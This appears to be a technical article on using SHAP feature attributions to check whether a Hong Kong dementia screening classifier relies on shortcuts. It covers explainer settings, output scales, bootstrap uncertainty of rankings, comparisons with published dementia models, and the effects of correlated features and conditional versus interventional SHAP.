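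The SHAP software's documentation suggests a background dataset of 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen people for TreeSHAP. By default, if developers supply background data, TreeSHAP computes interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. If they don't, it uses the number of training cases that followed each path through the trees, so the values have a different meaning. According to release notes from ModelOriented, if developers supply no background data to the R package *kernelshap* and explain predictions for at least 50 people, the package takes the background from those same people. For the Hong Kong classifier, the test participants would then serve as their own reference group.

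Interventional SHAP can combine feature values that no real person could have together, such as one person's word count and another's standardised score. Conditional SHAP avoids this by using values typical of similar patients, but it has its own problems when features are correlated.

### Output scale

Developers can explain the probability instead of the log-odds. In the first version of the example, where the reference patient has neither problem, recall then gets a SHAP value of about 0.46 and naming about 0.23. This makes recall twice as important as naming, compared with 1.7 times in log-odds, even though the model, the patient and the reference are the same.

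The ratio changes because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. An increase in log-odds from -1 to 1 raises the probability by 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. The same-sized increase from 3 to 5 raises it by only 4 points. Features that mainly affect people who are already at high risk therefore tend to rank lower on the probability scale.

SHAP values on the probability scale are easier for clinicians to understand, and they suit a clinic that refers people above a set predicted risk. The log-odds scale is better for finding out what a model has learned, because it doesn't shrink a feature's effect when the predicted risk is already high. Developers can compute both and report any marker or suspected shortcut whose rank depends on the scale.

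With default settings, TreeSHAP explains log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest, so the sizes of their SHAP values aren't comparable. An SVM's raw output is on a third scale, a score that shows which side of the boundary a person falls on and roughly how far from it.

KernelSHAP can convert probabilities to log-odds, but it averages the reference patients' probabilities first, which changes the starting point. For example, two reference patients with log-odds of -1 and 3 have average log-odds of 1, but their average probability of 0.61 converts to log-odds of 0.45.

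### Which patients to explain, and how many samples to draw

For checking a screening classifier, SHAP values are better computed on held-out participants, ideally ones who resemble the clinic's patients in age, severity and the proportion affected. Training participants are usually more numerous, so they give a more precise ranking of features, but the model may have memorised peculiarities of their data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains a heart disease model without separating training and test patients, which is reasonable for a tutorial on reading the plots.

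When an explainer estimates SHAP values instead of computing them exactly, its accuracy depends on the number of samples. By default, KernelSHAP evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, so with 21 features it evaluates 2,090, or about 0.1% of all coalitions. Too few samples make unimportant features look more important, because features are ranked by their average absolute SHAP values, where positive and negative errors don't cancel out. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everyone and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average absolute value will be about 0.04. Developers can repeat the calculation with different random seeds and increase the number of samples until the ranks stop changing.

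A more serious problem is a default setting that many users may not notice. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP in the SHAP software has kept only ten features in each explanation. With 21 features, at least 11 get a value of zero for each patient, whether or not the model uses them. The ten can differ from patient to patient, so a feature discarded for some patients may still appear in the overall ranking, but with too low an average. A weak shortcut could disappear this way. Developers should set this limit to the total number of features.

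Kang and colleagues report the settings of their SVM and plot the 20 highest-ranked features. They don't name the explainer, the background data, the output scale, the patients they explained or the number of samples. They probably used KernelSHAP or a permutation method, because TreeSHAP doesn't work on SVMs and exact calculation would have been very slow. If they used KernelSHAP with its ten-feature default, that setting could partly explain the low ranks of sentence repetition and semantic clustering.

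This information would take only a few lines to report. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions like these, and that authors should publish them with the result. They propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

### From SHAP values to a ranking

The ranking uses each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which ignores the signs. For n patients it is

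$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |\phi_i^{(k)}|$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of feature i for patient k. If the signs stayed, a feature that raised the risk of half the patients and lowered it for the other half could average zero.

A problem's rank depends on how common it is as well as on how strongly the model responds to it. Suppose 100 people take the invented test, and the reference patient has neither problem. Ten people have only poor naming, four have only low recall, and the rest have neither. Poor naming adds 1 for each of the ten, an average of 0.10 over the whole group. Low recall adds 2 for each of the four, an average of 0.08. Poor naming ranks first even though low recall has twice the effect on anyone who has it.

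A bar plot shows these averages, with one bar for each feature and the longest at the top. It doesn't show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the predicted risk. When a model sorts people into more than two groups, each bar may be split into coloured segments, one for each group. *Correlation vs causation in Alzheimer's disease* (2025) has such a plot for five groups. The Clinical Dementia Rating total has the longest bar and age is also prominent, but the plot doesn't show whether greater age made a particular diagnosis more or less likely.

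A beeswarm plot shows the direction of each feature's effect. Each feature has a row with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's score on that feature is low or high. For delayed recall, the developers would expect low scores on the right, where they raise the predicted risk, and high scores on the left. If the colours are mixed, the effect of recall on the prediction may depend on other features.

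Rare shortcuts are also easier to see in a beeswarm plot. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds of one patient in 50 and nothing to the others has an average SHAP value of only 0.04, but the dots for the affected patients lie far from the rest. In a survey of 14,407 Americans, Lundberg and colleagues used individual SHAP values this way to find uncommon factors with large effects on the risk of death.

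A waterfall plot explains the prediction for a single patient. It starts from the average prediction and adds the SHAP values one at a time until it reaches the patient's prediction. In a heart disease example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, one patient's type of chest pain lowers the predicted probability by 0.15, while the slope of part of the heart tracing raises it by 0.14. These nearly cancel, and with the other features the total change is -0.19. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this as about 36% below the average risk, which implies a fall from roughly 53% to 34%. Waterfall plots are useful for examining patients the classifier got wrong, but a few well-chosen examples can't replace an analysis of the whole group.

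### How certain the ranks are

The feature ranking would differ somewhat in another sample of 68 people. Developers can estimate how much it would vary with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They compute the SHAP values once, producing a table with a row for each of the 68 people and a column for each of the 21 features. They then draw 68 rows at random, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and rank the features again. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of a feature's ranks form an approximate 95% interval for its rank.

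These intervals are wide with only 68 people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.50 for delayed recall and 0.40 for education, and the difference between the two features' absolute values has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.5 / √68, or about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval from about -0.02 to 0.22. Education would rank above recall in about 5% of the resamples. With 400 people, the interval would narrow to between 0.05 and 0.15, and recall would clearly rank above education.

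The number of people with the AD-risk label also changes from one resample to the next. The Hong Kong test set has 25, but a resample could easily have as few as 17 or as many as 33. This could move a feature that matters mainly for these people several places in the ranking. Developers can keep the number at 25 by resampling people with and without the label separately, but this leaves out the uncertainty about the proportion, so they should do it only if they know what proportion to expect in the clinic.

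This bootstrap keeps the model and the background data fixed. Developers can also resample the background data, but they then have to recompute the SHAP values each time. Neither procedure accounts for changes that could come from retraining the model on different people.

A related approach is to count how often a feature ranks near the top across subsamples. *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a study of speech with 108 training participants, drew 100 subsamples, each containing 80% of the participants, and reports how often each language measure ranked among the top ten. Those rankings didn't come from SHAP, but the same count would work for SHAP values and is easier to read than 21 separate intervals.

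Resampling can't reveal that a model has fitted noise, because a feature that fits noise can rank high in every resample. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, found an extreme case in models that predicted which of 199 protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response. In every model that gave each gene its own weight, the name of the source gene received between 69% and 82% of the total SHAP value, although the models didn't need it. When González shuffled the gene names at random and repeated the analysis, they received just as large a share. There were 173 genes for 199 fragments, so a model could use the name almost as an identity number.

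The Hong Kong features are scores rather than names, so the effect there is probably much smaller. The same control would still be useful. The team could shuffle one column of the training data, retrain the SVM and measure the shuffled column's SHAP value. A real feature whose value is no larger than that does not belong in the ranking.

Kang and colleagues report no intervals for their ranking. If the 10-minute and 30-minute recall scores swapped places, it would hardly matter, because episodic memory would still be at the top. But the argument from the ranking would be much weaker if education moved above both. The most useful figure would therefore be the proportion of resamples in which education, or any other feature that isn't a disease marker, ranks above all the recall scores.

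## Comparing the ranking with clinical knowledge

Once the developers have SHAP values, they compare them with the table of expectations they wrote beforehand. For each feature, they check its rank, the direction and shape of its effect, and whether these hold in different groups of patients.

The ranking shows whether the strong markers as a group rank above the secondary ones, and whether anything that isn't a marker ranks higher than expected. These checks are more useful than comparing exact ranks, which is rarely worthwhile because they change from sample to sample. In the Hong Kong classifier, the recall scores rank above the secondary markers, as expected from the table.

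Picture naming ranks just after memory, which is more puzzling. People only have to name a lion, a rhino and a camel, so the test seems as easy as sentence repetition, which Kang and colleagues suspect ranks low because nearly everyone gets full marks. Perhaps the few people who fail picture naming are nearly all affected. Or people with little schooling may be less likely to know the word for a rhino, and the classifier may be using the test as a rough measure of education. Tabulating the naming scores against the label and years of schooling would take a few minutes and help to separate these explanations.

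The beeswarm plot shows the direction of a feature's effect. To see the shape of that effect, developers plot the feature's SHAP values against its actual values. The instructions for the Hong Kong system's report-writing agent classify standardised recall scores above -1 as normal, -1 to -1.5 as mild impairment, -1.5 to -2 as moderate, and anything lower as severe. The SHAP values should therefore keep rising as recall scores fall from -1 to -2. If they are flat there, the classifier's output does not respond to differences in recall in the range where clinicians pay most attention to it. A sudden step can be harmless. A person earns the single point for animal fluency by naming at least 11 animals, so a jump between 10 and 11 probably comes from the scoring rule.

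Developers then repeat these checks by age, sex, schooling and site. Small test sets make this difficult. Splitting the 25 at-risk people in the Hong Kong test set by schooling would leave about a dozen in each half. The team could instead divide all 402 participants into ten parts, train the SVM ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and compute SHAP values for the part left out. Each participant would then have SHAP values from a model trained without their data, although the values would come from ten slightly different models.

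A mismatch with the table is a reason to investigate, because it could be caused by a shortcut, a setting of the explainer, a peculiarity of the sample or a mistaken expectation. The developers should record each mismatch, its plausible explanations and a test that could distinguish between them. Kang and colleagues offer an explanation for each surprising result, such as a ceiling effect for sentence repetition, but they don't report testing any of these explanations. The ceiling effect would be easy to test by counting how many people got full marks.

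### Three rankings from dementia research

Published rankings differ a great deal, even when the models address similar questions. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* (Ashish and Turner, 2026) studied 7,268 people in the remote branch of ADNI, who answered questionnaires and retold short stories aloud on their phones. Of these, 574 said a health professional had told them they had dementia, Alzheimer's disease, MCI or a memory problem. A logistic regression with 13 features detected such reports with an AUROC of 0.875 among 1,817 held-out participants.

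The feature with the largest SHAP values was the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the person was worried about their memory or thinking. A 12-question scale of everyday difficulties came second and age third. Delayed story recall ranked lower, though above immediate recall. In a logistic regression, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Using the published coefficients, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 1.1 log-odds for memory concern and 0.3 for delayed recall.

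A reader could not have predicted this from a table that listed delayed recall as the strongest marker. The label probably explains it, since people who know they have a diagnosis have an obvious reason to worry about their memory. Among those with a diagnosis, 97% said they were worried, compared with 51% of the others. Ashish and Turner point out that worry could also have led people to seek a diagnosis. Either way, the question about worry may be less informative in a screening clinic, where the patients do not yet have a diagnosis.

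Ashish and Turner also tested a model without this question or a similar one about memory decline over the past year. Removing both questions lowered the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.853. Adding the speech measures raised the AUROC both with the two questions (from 0.857 to 0.875) and without them (from 0.827 to 0.853). Story recall and the other speech measures therefore added information despite their lower ranks, and the model performed nearly as well without its top-ranked feature.

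The OASIS-2 study by Ghiasi and colleagues kept the Clinical Dementia Rating out of the features. Its two best models classified each visit by whether the person had dementia, did not have it, or "converted", meaning they developed it during the study. One model was LightGBM, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost, and the other was a support vector classifier, the same type of model as the Hong Kong SVM. LightGBM classified 53 of the 76 test visits correctly and the support vector classifier 52, but their SHAP rankings were very different.

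For LightGBM, education had by far the largest SHAP values, both for people with dementia and for people without it. For converted people, age came first, followed by two measures related to head size, and the MMSE contributed very little. For the support vector classifier, the MMSE ranked first overall. A clinician who saw only that ranking would probably have approved of the model, while one who saw the LightGBM ranking would have questioned it. Yet LightGBM correctly classified all 17 visits by people with dementia, while the support vector classifier correctly classified 15 but had the higher AUROC (0.891 against 0.812).

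Some of the surprises have reasonable explanations. The MMSE could do little to identify people who converted because they averaged 28.7 points out of 30, compared with 29.2 for people who stayed healthy. Education differed between the groups, averaging 13.7 years for people with dementia and 15.1 for those without. But people who converted had the most schooling of all, at 15.5 years, so more schooling did not consistently go with lower risk in this sample. Only 14 people converted, which is too few to draw conclusions about education.

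Head size is harder to justify. Its average was nearly the same in all three groups, between 1,459 and 1,495 cubic centimetres. LightGBM also relied on changes in the atlas scaling factor, which describes how much a scan must be enlarged or shrunk to fit a standard brain. This factor mostly depends on the size of the skull, which doesn't change noticeably between an adult's visits, so much of the change is probably measurement error. The model may also have used head size to recognise individuals. The 150 participants had 373 scans between them, and a person's head size is nearly constant and nearly unique. A model could therefore memorise which training participants had dementia, much as González's models could memorise gene names. Shuffling head size among the training participants and retraining would help test this.

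In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) found a ranking that looks much more reassuring. They trained a small neural network on seven clinical features from ADNI and tested it on ADNI and on 1,703 records from OASIS-3, a separate American study. The MMSE ranked first in both datasets. The researchers also ranked the features with Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a reference input to the patient's actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. These rankings correlated with the SHAP rankings at 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3, where 1 means an identical order. With seven features, swapping two neighbouring features gives a correlation of 0.96.

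But in OASIS-3, the model's AUROC for separating normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.879 to 0.798. The AUROC of a version trained only to separate normal cognition from MCI fell from 0.903 to 0.563 (95% confidence interval 0.480 to 0.640), so that version may have been no better than guessing. Brima and colleagues conclude that a model's attributions can stay plausible while its predictions work differently in a new group. They also caution that the MMSE is close to the diagnostic process, so its high rank may partly reflect label circularity.

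The overall ranking also doesn't show how feature importance differs between diagnoses. In ADNI, low MMSE scores strongly raised the output for Alzheimer's disease, but the MMSE's SHAP values for MCI clustered around zero. Older age and lower scores on a digit test raised the output for MCI more. Developers who want to detect early impairment should therefore check the ranking for MCI separately.

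### Why agreement between two methods proves little

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both describe the same trained model, so they can agree even when that model has learned a shortcut. If a classifier uses only the hour of the appointment, both methods will rank the hour first.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also both mislead when they use the same poorly chosen reference patient. The invented classifier from the SHAP calculation has log-odds of -1 + 2L + N + L·N, where L stands for low delayed recall and N for poor picture naming. For a patient with both problems and a reference patient with neither, SHAP gives recall 2.5 and naming 1.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same values because, as it increases L and N together from 0 to 1, the output's sensitivity to L (2 + N) averages 2.5 and its sensitivity to N (1 + L) averages 1.5. If the reference patient already has low recall, both methods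 give recall 0 and naming 2, so neither explanation shows that the classifier uses memory.

Agreement between the SHAP ranking and clinical knowledge helps rule out some errors, such as too few SHAP samples or a mistake in the code. It suggests that the ranking describes the model accurately, but it doesn't show whether the model is any good.

### The direction of education

More schooling lowered the Hong Kong classifier's predicted risk, but under the education-adjusted cut-offs that Kang and colleagues cite, more schooling would raise the risk at a fixed score. The table shows the size of this adjustment by applying the 16th-percentile cut-offs from the study's fixed clinical rule to people who score 9 out of 13 on the six MoCA tasks.

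| Years of schooling | Cut-off at age 65–69 | Result for a score of 9 | Cut-off at age 70–79 | Result for a score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 7.4 | Not flagged | 6.5 | Not flagged |
| 4–6 | 8.2 | Not flagged | 7.8 | Not flagged |
| 7–9 | 9.1 | Flagged | 8.7 | Not flagged |
| 10–12 | 9.5 | Flagged | 9.5 | Flagged |
| More than 12 | 10.8 | Flagged | 9.5 | Flagged |

The word-list features don't support the argument from adjusted cut-offs either. The classifier already receives recall scores standardised for age and schooling, so if the labels depended on those scores, education would add little to the prediction. Adjusted cut-offs could therefore explain a positive effect of education or no effect, but not a negative one.

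Cognitive reserve is a better candidate, but it only partly fits the result. It can explain why educated people are diagnosed with dementia less often overall. The classifier, however, uses education together with test scores. If reserve lets educated people score well despite the disease, the more educated of two people with the same score may have the more advanced disease. That would again give education a positive effect.

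The labels could also be responsible. The six tasks account for only 13 of the MoCA's 30 points, and people with little schooling would probably also lose points on the tasks the classifier doesn't receive, such as copying a cube. If the assessors considered the whole test and did not fully adjust for schooling, education would help the classifier predict those lost points, and so the label.

Another possibility is that the team used conditional SHAP, which fills in test scores based on a person's schooling when that schooling is known. People with more schooling tend to score higher, so adding this information would lower their predicted risk even if the classifier ignored education.

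If the classifier lowers the predicted risk for educated people, it may penalise low schooling twice. People with little schooling tend to get lower raw scores, which raise their predicted risk, and their schooling then raises it further. Clinicians adjust their cut-offs to prevent this unfairness. The team could check for it by comparing false alarm rates between healthy people with little schooling and those with a lot. The test set has too few false alarms for this (three), so the team would need predictions for all 402 participants, again from models that were not trained on them.

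Ashish and Turner's data show that a difference in education between groups can disappear once a model accounts for the other features. People with a diagnosis had less education on average, but in the full model an increase of one standard deviation in education multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.15. Their participants were American volunteers who reported their own diagnoses, so the result may not apply in Hong Kong. The result still shows why developers should decide in advance whether an expected direction applies to the raw difference between groups or to people with the same test scores.

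### How much a matching ranking proves

A matching ranking is strong evidence against a shortcut only if models that use shortcuts would usually produce a different one. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their classifier is sound, meaning that it doesn't depend on a shortcut. Suppose also that delayed recall ranks first in 95% of sound models and in 80% of models that use a shortcut. If recall ranks first, the probability that the classifier is sound becomes

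$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{recall first}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The check raises the probability that the model uses no shortcut only slightly, from 50% to 54%. If recall ranked first in just 20% of models that use a shortcut, the same result would raise it to 83%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for dementia classifiers, but the less favourable case seems closer to the Hong Kong study. Recall is probably the best predictor in the data, so it can still rank first when the model also uses a moderate shortcut through another feature. A shortcut that works through recall, such as words missing from one clinic's transcripts, would push recall up the ranking.

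Failing the check can be more informative than passing it. With the 80% figure, recall does not rank first in 5% of sound models and 20% of the others, so a failure lowers the probability that the classifier is sound from 50% to 20%. This makes the check worth running, even though a pass is only weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

Choosing among several models weakens the evidence further. In the OASIS-2 study, two models with almost the same accuracy had very different rankings, so a less careful team could have published only the one that looked better. Suppose developers train three models and report one in which recall ranks first. In the favourable case, recall has a 20% chance of ranking first in a model that uses a shortcut. If the three results are independent, the chance that it ranks first in at least one of three such models is 1 - 0.8³, or about 49%. The probability that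 the reported model is sound then falls from 83% to about 67%. Developers should therefore report the rankings of all the models they considered.

The comparison is more informative if it includes a result that a suspected shortcut would be likely to change. For example, researchers who suspect that recording quality differs between clinics could check whether recall has the same SHAP pattern at each clinic. Suppose 90% of sound models would pass that check but only 30% of the others. If the two checks are independent, passing both would raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 78%, even with the unfavourable 80% figure for the ranking.

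### Confirmation bias and the dispute over explanation

People tend to accept evidence more readily when it supports what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that explanations of medical models invite this bias. Clinicians find it hard not to read an explanation as causal, so they may trust a poor model or reject a good one depending on whether its explanation fits what they know. The paper argues that trust should rest on validating a model's predictions and on studying how its use affects decisions.

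Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation that shows how a good model could be rejected. In their simulated population, older people are more likely to have kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make hospital admission more likely. Younger hospital patients are therefore more likely to have been admitted because of kidney disease, while older patients are admitted for many other reasons. The researchers trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, and SHAP showed that older age lowered the predicted risk of kidney disease.

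The negative effect of age was correct for hospital patients, though it would have been wrong for the general population. On 100,000 further simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred. A clinician who knows that kidney disease becomes more common with age could easily mistake the negative effect for a fault. The developers' table should therefore give the direction expected among the people who will use the clinic. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge face validity, meaning whether a model looks right to an expert.

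Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation against seven common criticisms. They accept that confirmation bias is a problem but compare it to the misuse of p-values, which has not led researchers to abandon significance tests. They propose training users, as European rules already require for medical devices. They also argue that researchers need not choose between explanation and clinical trials. Trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it makes sense to discard a clinically implausible model before starting one.

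*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model trained on intensive care records to predict which patients would die, using many variables without first selecting them. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could go wrong in any hospital with different religious customs, and checking its accuracy on the original data would not have revealed this.

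The priest's visit was easy to recognise as a shortcut because it was a separate feature with no medical role. Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about health records, where a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, unlike a single pixel in an image. But a clear name can also mislead. Any clinician would accept a feature called "words recalled after ten minutes" as clinically relevant, even if some of its variation comes from a poor microphone. Clinicians who read a ranking can therefore spot shortcuts that look out of place, but are likely to miss those inside an accepted marker.

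Discarding a model early only because a feature's effect has a surprising direction is also riskier than Cinà and colleagues suggest. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, doing so would have eliminated a model that worked well in its intended setting. The doctors who heard about the asthma rule did better by working out what could have caused the pattern.

### Whether people notice a flawed model

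The check also depends on the people who review the explanation, and their approval is easy to obtain. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten clinicians several kinds of explanation for a heart disease model. The overall SHAP plot was rated most useful, at 4.5 out of 5. It ranked systolic blood pressure first, which the paper describes as consistent with clinical knowledge. One typical comment was that the plot "clearly highlights the most important risk drivers", which treats the model's most influential features as facts about the disease. The study did not include a deliberately flawed explanation, so the ratings don't show whether the clinicians would have noticed one.

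Experiments that measure decisions are less encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. None reliably made their decisions more accurate, but several made the reviewers more confident. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. The version that corresponds to interventional SHAP raised them by 11%, which could be chance.

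Reviewers were much less likely to decide correctly when the model's score was wrong. They may have accepted the model's mistakes, or those cases may have been difficult for everyone. Most of the cases concerned fraud, credit or income, and the reviewers judged individual cases, not a ranking for the whole model. Clinicians with time to study a ranking might do better. But *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites earlier research in which experts who received incorrect advice from a model made about as many errors as non-experts. In that research, making models more explainable did not solve the problem, and in some cases it may have made mistakes harder to detect.

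Some studies of doctors don't vary the explanation in the way this question requires. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* gave doctors safe and deliberately unsafe treatment recommendations, but the explanations were identical for both versions of a case, so the doctors could not have used a difference in the explanations to recognise the unsafe advice.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a better way to test reviewers. For ten cases, the researchers created false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features. Experts confirmed that none of the shuffled explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation, and the reviewing clinicians did not know that the explanations were false.

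Developers of a screening classifier could do the same with their SHAP ranking. They would show clinicians the real ranking and several altered ones, unlabeled, and ask whether each was clinically reasonable. Some alterations should be subtle, such as moving education above half of the recall scores or reversing the direction of one feature. If the clinicians approve the altered rankings about as often as the real one, their approval is not evidence that the classifier is sound.

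## When features are correlated or masked

When several features carry the same information, a SHAP ranking can place a disease marker too high or too low, even if the classifier is sound and its SHAP values are correct. The model can rely on one of these features or a little on each, which changes the ranking but not the predictions.

The Hong Kong dementia classifier has many such features, because Kang and colleagues calculated several of its inputs from other inputs.

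| Feature | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Difference between the delays, in words | The two word counts |
| Difference between the delays, in standardised scores | The two standardised scores |
| Digit span total | The forwards and backwards scores |
| Sentence repetition total | The scores for the two sentences |
| Animal fluency pass mark | The number of animals (11 or more) |
| Standardised recall score at each delay | The word count at that delay, age and schooling |

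Five of the 21 features therefore add no information of their own, and the two standardised scores add only information about age and schooling. Other features overlap only partly. The two word counts are probably strongly correlated, since they come from the same list 20 minutes apart.

The two difference features are not interchangeable. The sample participant recalled seven words both times, so the difference in words is zero. But the standardised score rose from -0.18 to 0.08, probably because people usually recall slightly fewer words after the longer delay.

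### Whether recall masks semantic clustering

Kang and colleagues could be right that the word counts mask semantic clustering and keep its SHAP values low, since people can only group words they recall. The sample reports and prompts include clustering counts for six recall trials. The count was 1 in the trials with one, two or three recalled words, and 2 in the trial with four. The participant who recalled seven words at both delays had a count of 2 after 10 minutes and 4 after 30. In these trials, clustering rises with recall but also varies when recall stays the same, and that variation could be useful or noise.

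Masking is only one possible reason for the low SHAP values. Clustering might not predict the label at all, the SVM might have failed to learn a real pattern, or the explainer might have dropped the feature. The team could distinguish between these with a few checks:

- Measure how well clustering alone separates the two groups. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, there is probably nothing to mask.
- Compare affected and healthy people who recalled the same number of words. If they cluster differently, clustering contains information that the word count lacks, so masking can't be the whole explanation.
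- Retrain the SVM without the recall scores and recompute the SHAP values. If recall was masking clustering, clustering should now rank higher. The team would have to remove all six recall features, because a standardised score left in the model could mask clustering just as well as a word count.

Masking can also hide a shortcut. Suppose each clinic has its own recording device, and a model receives both the clinic and the device as features. If the model uses only the device, interventional SHAP gives the clinic a value of zero. Developers who suspected the clinic was a shortcut would see it ranked last and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on where people were tested.

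### How copies change the ranking

An invented linear model shows how much duplicate features can matter. Its inputs are two identical recall scores and one naming score, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Higher scores mean worse performance. Because the means are 0, each interventional SHAP value is the feature's weight times the person's score. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.80, so each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.80 times the size of its weight.

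| Weights (recall, copy of recall, naming) | Recall | Copy of recall | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1.2 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1, 1, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5, -3, 1.2 | 3.99 | 2.39 | 0.96 |

Each patient gets the same prediction under all three sets of weights, because the weights on the two recall scores always add up to 2. But when the model splits that weight equally between the two scores, naming ranks above memory. Delayed and immediate story recall may have shared credit similarly in Ashish and Turner's ranking.

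Shortcuts can drop down the list for the same reason. Suppose the model also relies on a difference between two test sites, with a total weight of 1.2. If one feature represents the site, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.96, the same as for naming. If the model spreads the weight evenly over three identical features, such as three measures of recording quality that always rise and fall together, each gets only 0.32. This makes the shortcut much easier to overlook, although it affects the predictions as much as before.

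In one respect, this strengthens the Hong Kong result. The word-list features ranked highest even though SHAP split credit among them, so the bar for any one of them may understate how much the classifier relies on memory.

However, the number of word-list features also affects what the SVM learns. Its kernel measures how similar two people are by adding up their squared differences on every feature. Eight of those differences come from the word list and only one from picture naming, so memory starts with more weight. Kang and colleagues don't report whether they put the features on a common scale first. If they didn't, a word count out of 16 could affect the similarity far more than a naming score out of 3. The high rank of recall may therefore partly reflect how the team set up the inputs.

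### Interventional and conditional SHAP

When features are correlated, the ranking also depends on whether the explainer fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones (interventional SHAP) or based on them (conditional SHAP).

The difference is easiest to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated features. In this invented example, $x_1$ is the number of words a person missed and $x_2$ is the background noise in the recording. Both are standardised and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. The classifier's output is

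$$f = 2x_1$$

so it doesn't use noise at all. The person being explained missed fewer words than average and had a quieter recording than average, with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$.

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed words | -2 | -2 |
| Noise | 0 | -1.8 |
| Both | -2 | -2 |

The two methods differ only when noise is known and the number of missed words isn't. Interventional SHAP then uses the average number of missed words, which is 0. Conditional SHAP uses the number expected for someone with such a quiet recording, which is 0.9 × -1 = -0.9. The classifier doubles this to -1.8.

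Averaging over the two possible orders gives the conditional SHAP values:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-2 - (-1.8)\big) = -1.1$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-2 - (-2)\big) = -0.9$$

Interventional SHAP assigns -2 to the feature that the classifier uses and 0 to the one it doesn't, whereas conditional SHAP gives the unused feature 45% of the credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives a general formula for linear models with two features. When a person has the same standardised value on both features, the unused feature's share is half the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 would still give it 25% of the credit.

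Suppose a second classifier has the output $2x_2$, so it uses only noise. Interventional SHAP gives 0 for missed words and -2 for noise, which exposes the shortcut. Conditional SHAP gives -0.9 and -1.1, almost the same values as for the classifier that uses only memory, so a developer could easily mistake one classifier for the other.

### The case for each method

Rozenfeld summarises Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's causal argument for interventional SHAP. They distinguish between a real quantity, such as the noise in a room, and the number that represents it in the model's input. The real quantities may affect each other or share a cause, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. Anyone can change one number without changing the others, and interventional SHAP measures how this affects the output.

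Rozenfeld goes further and calls conditional SHAP fundamentally unsound. With two features, it gives the same result as averaging over two causal assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first. Both may be false. In the example, conditional SHAP treats noise partly as a cause of missed words, although the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

The main argument for conditional SHAP is that the interventional method has to run the model on people who couldn't exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the other two. If an explainer replaces only the third, it no longer equals that product. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output on them is little evidence of what it learned from real ones.

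The same thing would happen with the Hong Kong features. Suppose the patient is the sample participant who recalled two words and then one, and the background person recalled seven both times, so their difference is zero. When SHAP takes only the ten-minute count from the patient and the rest from the background person, the SVM receives counts of two and seven with a difference of zero. This combination is impossible, but the SVM's output for it still goes into the patient's SHAP values.

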